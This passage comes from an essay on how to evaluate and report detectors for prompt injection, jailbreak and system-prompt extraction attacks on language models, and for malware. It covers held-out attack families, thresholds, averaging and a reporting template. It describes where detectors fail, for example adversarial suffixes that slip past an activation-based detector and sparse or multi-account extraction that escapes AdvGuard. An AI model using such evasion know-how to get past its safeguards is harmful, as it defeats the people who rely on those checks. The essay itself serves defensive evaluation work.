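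The imbalance probably explains only part of the fall. For one of the six models, LLaMA-2-7B, the published precision and F1 imply that the entropy detector caught about 85% of attacks in the ordinary test and flagged about 22% of benign prompts. With those rates, the imbalance alone would lower F1 from 0.82 to about 0.60, 0.56 and 0.56 for the three pools. The actual averages over all six models are about 0.1 lower than that. A threshold chosen without the held-out family may explain the rest. The detection rate and FPR in each fold would be enough to check this.

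The choice of benign prompts also affects the comparison. Alshaalan and Rodrigues selected theirs so that average perplexity couldn't separate them from the attacks. When they kept the same attacks but used benign prompts with about three times the perplexity, the baseline's F1 in the ordinary test fell from 0.773 to 0.744, while the entropy detector's rose from 0.814 to 0.822. This increased the entropy detector's lead from 0.04 to 0.08.

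### Near-perfect scores on one narrow kind of attack

AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system prompt, did far better on held-out attacks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn and reported a mean recall of 99.98%, with no false positives.

AdvGuard first scores each prompt by itself. It also links similar prompts from the same user session into a graph, and once a linked group is large enough, a neural network classifies whether its structure looks like an attack. The network uses how similar the prompts are and how they are connected, but not their words. Attackers who rephrase the same question many times produce similar graph structures whichever method they use, which is a good reason to expect the detector to generalize across these four families.

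All four attack families pursue the same goal and send many related prompts in one session, which is a reason not to compare the 99.98% with the much lower scores in the other tests. A harder test would hold out an attack method that needs only a few prompts or makes its prompts look unrelated. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions and sparse attacks may escape early detection, and they exclude attackers who spread their prompts over several accounts from their threat model.

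The held-out score is higher than most of AdvGuard's ordinary scores. When Nayan and colleagues mixed each attack with each of five benign prompt sets in turn, recall ranged from 91.14% to 100% and the FPR reached 3.4%. A detector shouldn't do better on families it hasn't trained on, so the two tests probably differ in other ways as well. We therefore can't use the difference between their scores to measure how much holding out a family lowers AdvGuard's performance.

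Even among four attacks with the same goal, the choice of families can change how another detector looks. The table gives average recall over the five kinds of benign traffic, calculated from the published results of the ordinary test:

| Attacks counted | PromptGuard 2 | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The two that PromptGuard 2 handles best | 94.5% | 96.9% |
| All four | 70.3% | 97.0% |

On the first two attacks, PromptGuard 2 is only 2.4 points behind, although it flags more benign prompts. Its average on all four is much lower because it caught only 57% of attacks made with PLeak and 35% of those made with LeakAgent. In Fomin's test, the same detector caught every extraction attempt in Mosscap. The label "extraction attacks" is evidently too broad to describe what a detector was tested on.

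### One request repeated 500 times

Grouping by method can also hide how little variety a family contains. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve jailbreak families and found that all the prompts in one family, SAA, made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix. A test on 500 of these prompts gives little evidence of how a detector would handle the same method applied to other requests.

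Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a new set, SAA-850, from 850 different harmful requests, using the original template and suffixes. They used it to test MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. The references come from other collections than the twelve jailbreak families, so MTK meets all twelve as unfamiliar attacks. The table gives its detection rates at an FPR of about 5%:

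| Prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, one request | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| SAA-850 | 11.2% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| SAA-850 without the suffix | 93.5% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 6.7% |

The extra variety barely changed the detection rates. MTK still missed nearly all of the attacks on three of the four models, so the repeated request hadn't caused its failure. On the two Llama models, the suffix caused it, since MTK caught most of the same requests without the suffix. AUROC changed more, falling from 0.918 to 0.851 on Llama-3 and from 0.850 to 0.745 on Vicuna, so the original set had overstated how well the detector ranked prompts.

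Tehabsim and colleagues didn't re-optimise the suffixes for the new requests, and some of the 850 prompts may no longer work as jailbreaks. The detection rates measure how many attack prompts MTK flags, not how much harm it would prevent.

The 100% detection rate on Mistral is less reliable than it appears in the table. Across 50 runs with different random seeds, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from zero to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. Changing only the reference prompts produced the same range. On Llama-2, a small change in the threshold raised detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%, because nearly all SAA prompts had scores in the same narrow range.

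A family like this can determine which detector looks best. On Llama-2, the windowed perplexity baseline caught every SAA prompt and ranked first of five detectors on that family. Its average detection rate over all twelve families was 25.2%, the lowest of the five.

The list of twelve families also counts one persuasion technique three times, with a different language model writing the prompts each time. These three families together have only 100 prompts but a quarter of the weight in the average. Merging them into one family would raise MTK's average detection rate by 0 to 4 points, depending on the language model.

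### Adding examples of one family can hurt the others

Tehabsim and colleagues tried the obvious remedy for a missed family, which is to give the detector examples of it. They replaced 200 of MTK's malicious references with prompts in the style of SAA. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with more prompts from the original source. They adjusted the threshold each time to keep the false positive rate near 5%.

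| Language model | SAA, control | SAA, with SAA examples | Other 11 families, control | Other 11 families, with SAA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, detection of SAA rose from almost nothing to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell by 6 to 7 points. On Mistral, the change made all the results worse. Llama-2 was the only model on which the detector improved on SAA without getting worse on the other families.

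Whether the change counts as an improvement can depend on whether the test includes one attack family. On Llama-3, the average over all twelve families rises from 72.3% to 75.0%, because the gain on SAA outweighs the losses. Without SAA, the average falls from 78.9% to 72.7%, and an evaluator would reject the change. The same reversal occurs on Vicuna.

This result is also an exception to a pattern in the network tests, where training on more kinds of attack generally seemed to help detect unseen ones. MTK has a fixed number of references, so adding one kind means removing another. It also flags prompts that differ from normal benign prompts, and new references change what counts as normal. A detector that learns from a growing training set might not have this problem.

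### Benign traffic and the test regime

The same experiments show how much a detection rate can depend on the benign prompts used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues first set MTK's threshold to give an FPR of 5% on Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, that threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the language model. When they set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% rate is accurate for users whose prompts resemble Dolly's, but few real users seem to write such prompts.

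A stricter limit on false alarms also changes the ranking. On Llama-3 at an FPR of 5%, MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on average and a logistic regression on activations caught 68.3%. At an FPR of 1%, MTK caught 17.4% and the logistic regression caught 41.6%, although MTK had the higher AUROC.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared a wider range of detectors, from simple word-based models to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They tested the detectors on prompts like those in training, on prompts from other sources, and on a benchmark with hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble attacks. Averaged over three splits of the data, transformers did best on prompts like those in training and on the main test with new sources, but a simple word-based model was unexpectedly competitive on the hard negatives.

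Akinrele and Gowda also tried adding explicit signs of an attack, such as text that poses as a system prompt. This gave small gains in some tests and improved detection at low FPRs in harder ones. No detector was best in every test, so a developer whose users often write harmless prompts about security might reasonably choose a different detector based on the hard negatives, which would tell them more than the other two tests.

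## What to report beside a robustness result

A robustness figure depends on the detector, the attack set, the threshold and the way the evaluator combines the results. For an average over G families or attacks, the figure is

R = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_G D_G

where D₁ to D_G are the detection rates at the chosen threshold and the weights w add up to 1. Equal weights give a family-averaged score, and weights in proportion to size give a pooled one. Worst-case robustness is the lowest D instead of a weighted sum.

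An R of 90% could mean that the detector catches nine in ten files from every family, or that it catches every file from nine families and none from the tenth. Readers also need to know which families were held out to repeat the test or to compare the result fairly with another detector's 85% on a different attack set.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that no two published figures for defences of language models that use outside tools were comparable, because the tests followed no common protocol. One test used a single server that the researchers tried by hand, while another used a generated benchmark of 70,448 records.

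### A reporting template

The report should first identify the exact version of the detector. For a language model, the product name isn't enough. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) found that robustness to jailbreaks changed between snapshots of the same model and with quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. The report should then state ten things about the test.

1. The families and evasion attacks in the test, by name. A large number of files doesn't guarantee variety, because one polymorphic family can produce thousands of distinct files. Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, ask authors to name the families so that readers can tell which malware a method works on.
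2. The families and attacks left out, with the reason for each. Readers can judge the effect of a rule such as "at least 50 files", but not of an omission they don't know about. Arp and colleagues say that evaluators must not remove files with uncertain labels from the test data, because this biases the sample. Malicious files without a clear family can form a separate group in the results.
3. What the evaluator held out of each stage, from feature selection to threshold setting, and whether pretraining data may have included it. Even a partial leak can matter. When Evertz and colleagues leaked 20% of the test data into a model's fine-tuning, its F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11.
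4. The limits on each evasion attack, including the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also ask for the attack's settings, because an attack can fail simply by stopping too soon. They suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether it succeeds more often.
5. The false positive rate (FPR), both intended and measured, and the source of the benign samples. Zaro set thresholds for an FPR of 1%, but in the split by time they flagged 1.4% to 1.6% of the later benign traffic.
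6. The result for each family, with the number of samples, because a rate measured on ten files is much less certain than the same rate measured on 1,000.
7. The worst family and the worst attack, since an average can hide both.
8. The averaging rule. Readers can recalculate a family-averaged or pooled score from item 6, but they need to know which one the headline uses.
9. The variation between training runs with different random seeds, with the result of every run, because the average may not resemble any of them.
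10. Whether the evaluator fixed the list of families and attacks before seeing any results. Otherwise readers have to consider that the choice may favour the detector.

The source of the benign samples in item 5 can change the detection rate a great deal. Arp and colleagues trained an Android detector on benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware in the test. When the malware also came from Google Play, the detector caught only 84.6%, though accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the first test, the address of the Google Play store was one of the strongest signs of a benign app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

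For evasion attacks, a stricter version of item 7 is to report the share of files that the detector catches under every attack. Suppose one attack gets 20 of 100 files past the detector and a second attack gets a different 20 past it. The detection rate is 80% under either attack, so worst-case robustness is 80%. But an attacker who can try both attacks on each file gets 40 files past the detector, so the stricter figure is only 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the stricter figure, although they note that the two are often close in practice.

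Item 10 requires a written record made before the test. Commercial testers already have a form for this, the *Test Plan Template and Usage Directions* (2020) from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). It gives the structure of a plan that complies with AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). Academic researchers could publish a dated list of families and attacks before training their detectors. They could still add an attack or change the study's aim later, provided they said so, as Zaro does.

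Developers may worry that reporting this much detail helps attackers. Carlini and colleagues respond with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Defenders may keep a small secret, such as a key, if they can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A detector that is safe only while nobody knows its test results doesn't meet this standard.

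The principle doesn't settle every case. A table showing that a product misses 70% of one malware family helps the people who write that malware until the developer fixes the problem, so a short delay before publication seems reasonable. Working attack code is more dangerous than a description of the attack. Pendlebury released a tool for spotting unfamiliar files as open source, but shared the code of an Android evasion attack through a private repository that other researchers could request access to. These risks don't justify hiding the names of the attacks or the limits on them.

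Running every attack can take weeks of computing time. That is a better reason for running fewer attacks than for leaving out the results of those that were run. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of diverse attacks, each adapted to the detector, to a massive table of similar ones. An evaluator who has time for only three attacks can still list the others that seemed relevant and say that they were not run.

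Poor reporting also shifts work onto the people who later check the results. Carlini and colleagues mention researchers who re-examined defences published at one conference in 2018 and spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier project that took more than eight person-years to check by hand whether the results of nearly 750 papers on AI in security could be reproduced.

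### How little a few families can show

Suppose that a detector catches 99%, 95%, 90% and 30% of the files from four held-out families. The average is 78.5%. If the four families were a random sample of all families, a 95% t-interval would estimate how far this average may be from the average over all of them. The standard deviation of the four rates is 32.5 points, and the interval extends

3.18 × 32.5 / √4 = 52 points

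on either side. The factor 3.18 comes from the t-distribution for four observations, and is this large because four values give only a rough idea of the spread. The interval runs from 27% to 130%. Its upper end is impossible, which shows that the formula suits such uneven results badly, but the lesson that four families leave the average very uncertain is sound.

Testing more files from the same four families would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the differences between families. With the same spread, narrowing it to 10 points on either side would take about 43 families.

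If the evaluator drops the fourth family, the average rises to 94.7% and the interval shrinks to about 11 points on either side, so selective reporting makes the result look both better and more certain. The omitted 30% is far below anything a reader would expect from the other three results.

Additional training runs don't replace additional families. Zaro measured the gap between robustness and average held-out detection, and for XGBoost the 95% interval over five runs was ±6.7 points. That interval estimates how much the gap would change in new runs on the same six families. An interval calculated over the six families, using Zaro's published averages, puts XGBoost's held-out detection rate at 40% ± 48 points. A paper that reports only the interval over runs can leave readers far too confident about detection of a seventh family.

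The same mistake can occur when comparing detectors. Zaro had four detectors and five runs of each, which gives 20 pairs of scores. Treating these pairs as independent would have made the correlation between robustness and held-out detection look significant (p < 0.001). Zaro counted only the four detectors, and the correlation was not significant.

Even the wide intervals are calculated as if the families were a random sample, which they aren't. A family gets into a test because somebody collected its files, an antivirus product named it, and it had enough files to meet the minimum size. Families that share code also carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Above all, the evaluator can't sample families that don't exist yet, and malware writers may design those to avoid current detectors. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the interval, but nobody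 can calculate from the test how much larger.

The lowest result isn't a safe minimum either. If the four tested families and the next one really were random draws, each of the five would be equally likely to be the hardest, so the next family would have a 20% chance of being harder than all four.

Carlini and colleagues accept that any finite set of attacks is arbitrary, since they think it would be impossible to write a complete list of the experiments an evaluation should contain. An arbitrary set can still support a fair comparison if everyone uses the same one. Over Zaro's six families, the interval around the random forest's average is ±25 points and the interval around XGBoost's is ±48, so the two overlap heavily. When the detectors are compared family by family, the random forest leads by 36 points, ±31. The interval for the difference is narrower than XGBoost's own because some families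 are easy for both detectors, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared effect. Readers can make this calculation only if the paper gives the result for each family.

### One claim written out in full

Imagine a Windows malware detector called Larch, whose developers announce that it "detects 97% of malware from unseen families". Behind this claim is a leave-one-group-out test on the four families above:

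| Held-out family | Test files | Average detection rate | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 99% | 98–99% |
| B | 800 | 95% | 93–97% |
| C | 150 | 90% | 87–93% |
| D | 50 | 30% | 12–54% |

The 97% is a pooled score, and family A supplies 80% of the files. A full version of the claim could read as follows:

Larch 1.2 had an average detection rate of 78.5% across four held-out families, and detected 97.4% of their files when pooled. Its lowest rate was 30%, on family D. We set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1% on benign files from software download sites, and measured 1.3% on other benign files from the same sites. We tested every family in our collection with at least 50 files, and fixed the list of families before the first run. We left six smaller families, with 90 files in total, out of both training and testing. For each test, we removed the held-out family,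 including files under its other known names, before choosing features, training the detector and setting the threshold. We trained Larch five times per family. We did not test files altered to evade detection.

Together with the table, this takes less than a page. A reader can now infer several things that the short claim left open:

- Larch can recognise most files from families A, B and C without having trained on them.
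- Its detection of family D depends heavily on the training run, so a single run would have been a poor guide.
- Another detector tested on the same files at the same FPR is directly comparable with Larch, whichever average its developers prefer.

Other conclusions would still go too far:

- Larch won't necessarily catch 78.5% of the next new family, or even 30% of it.
- Novelty didn't necessarily cause the misses on family D, because the developers never tested Larch on those files with the family in training.
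- The results say little about a version of Larch trained on hundreds of families, because each version in this test trained on only three.
- They also leave open how Larch would handle altered files, and how many of its alarms would be real on a computer where malware is rare.

A buyer may still want one number, since busy buyers won't read ten items for every product. The developers can lead with one if it suits the buyer's decision and the details are close by. For someone who wants protection from unfamiliar malware, that number is the family average, ideally with the 30% beside it.

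Buyers can also use the full table to calculate their own weighted score. Suppose a company expects half of the malware it faces to resemble family D, with the rest split equally among the others. Larch's weighted score for that company would be 0.5 × 30% plus a sixth of each of the other three rates, or 62%. The developers couldn't have chosen these weights in advance, because they depend on the buyer.

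### How often papers follow the published guidance

Much of this advice is old. Rossow and colleagues asked malware researchers to explain how they selected their samples, to balance the families, and to use different families for training and testing if they claim to detect unfamiliar malware. They also asked authors to examine what a detector had caught, since hundreds of correct alarms could all come from one family. Carlini and colleagues added detailed advice on evaluating defences against evasion attacks, such as testing a defence on more than the attack used to train it. Arp and colleagues covered everything from data collection to deployment, and asked for a precise description of the attacker.

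The guide *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (August 2026) still recommends that researchers read Rossow and Arp before they design an experiment, and describes this as a better use of a week than more tuning.

Surveys suggest that researchers often don't follow this kind of advice. Rossow and colleagues reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware, and 81% of them named the families they used. Eight papers suggested that their methods worked on previously unseen types of malware, but none discussed separating families between training and testing. Only 48% of the papers to which the question applied explained why their method had missed malware. The median paper used eight families, and five papers used only one. With eight families as uneven as Larch's four, the t-interval would still extend 27 points on either side.

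*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) surveys benchmarks for side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as how long a processor takes to respond. The survey isn't about malware, but the flaws it lists include omitted benchmarks and missing information.

| Survey | Papers reviewed | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Arp and colleagues | 30 on machine learning in security | Each had at least three of ten pitfalls, and the papers discussed 22% of the cases |
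| Evertz and colleagues | 72 on language models and security, 2023–2024 | Each had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed 15.7% of the cases |
| *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* | 83 on side-channel attacks, 2014–2024 | 92.8% had at least one full flaw out of 19 |

These surveys checked for different lists of pitfalls in different kinds of papers, so the percentages don't show whether reporting has improved. The most relevant result here is that papers discussed few of the pitfalls found in them. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid, as when a company doesn't disclose a model's training data, but a paper can always mention them. This is partly why Evertz and colleagues recorded whether each paper mentioned its pitfalls.

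The counts also involve judgement. *SoK* (2026), which checks 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security for 11 pitfalls, reports 81.5% agreement on which pitfalls were present. Arp and colleagues consulted 135 authors whose papers they had reviewed, and 49 replied. On average, these authors agreed with 63% of the findings about their own work, though all of them accepted that at least one pitfall might apply. Authors have an interest in disagreeing, but the reviewers worked only from the papers and may have missed precautions that the authors didn't describe.

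Neither Arp and colleagues nor Evertz and colleagues counted how many papers name the excluded families or report every attack their authors ran. The figures from Rossow and colleagues come closest, but they cover papers that are now at least 15 years old, so it is hard to say how common selective reporting of attacks is today. A published paper rarely contains evidence of an attack that its authors ran and left out, so such cases would be hard to count even in a new survey unless more authors published their plans in advance.

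Following a checklist doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 failed to satisfy some items. They recommend that other researchers repeat even careful evaluations with new attacks. They estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-examined existing ones.
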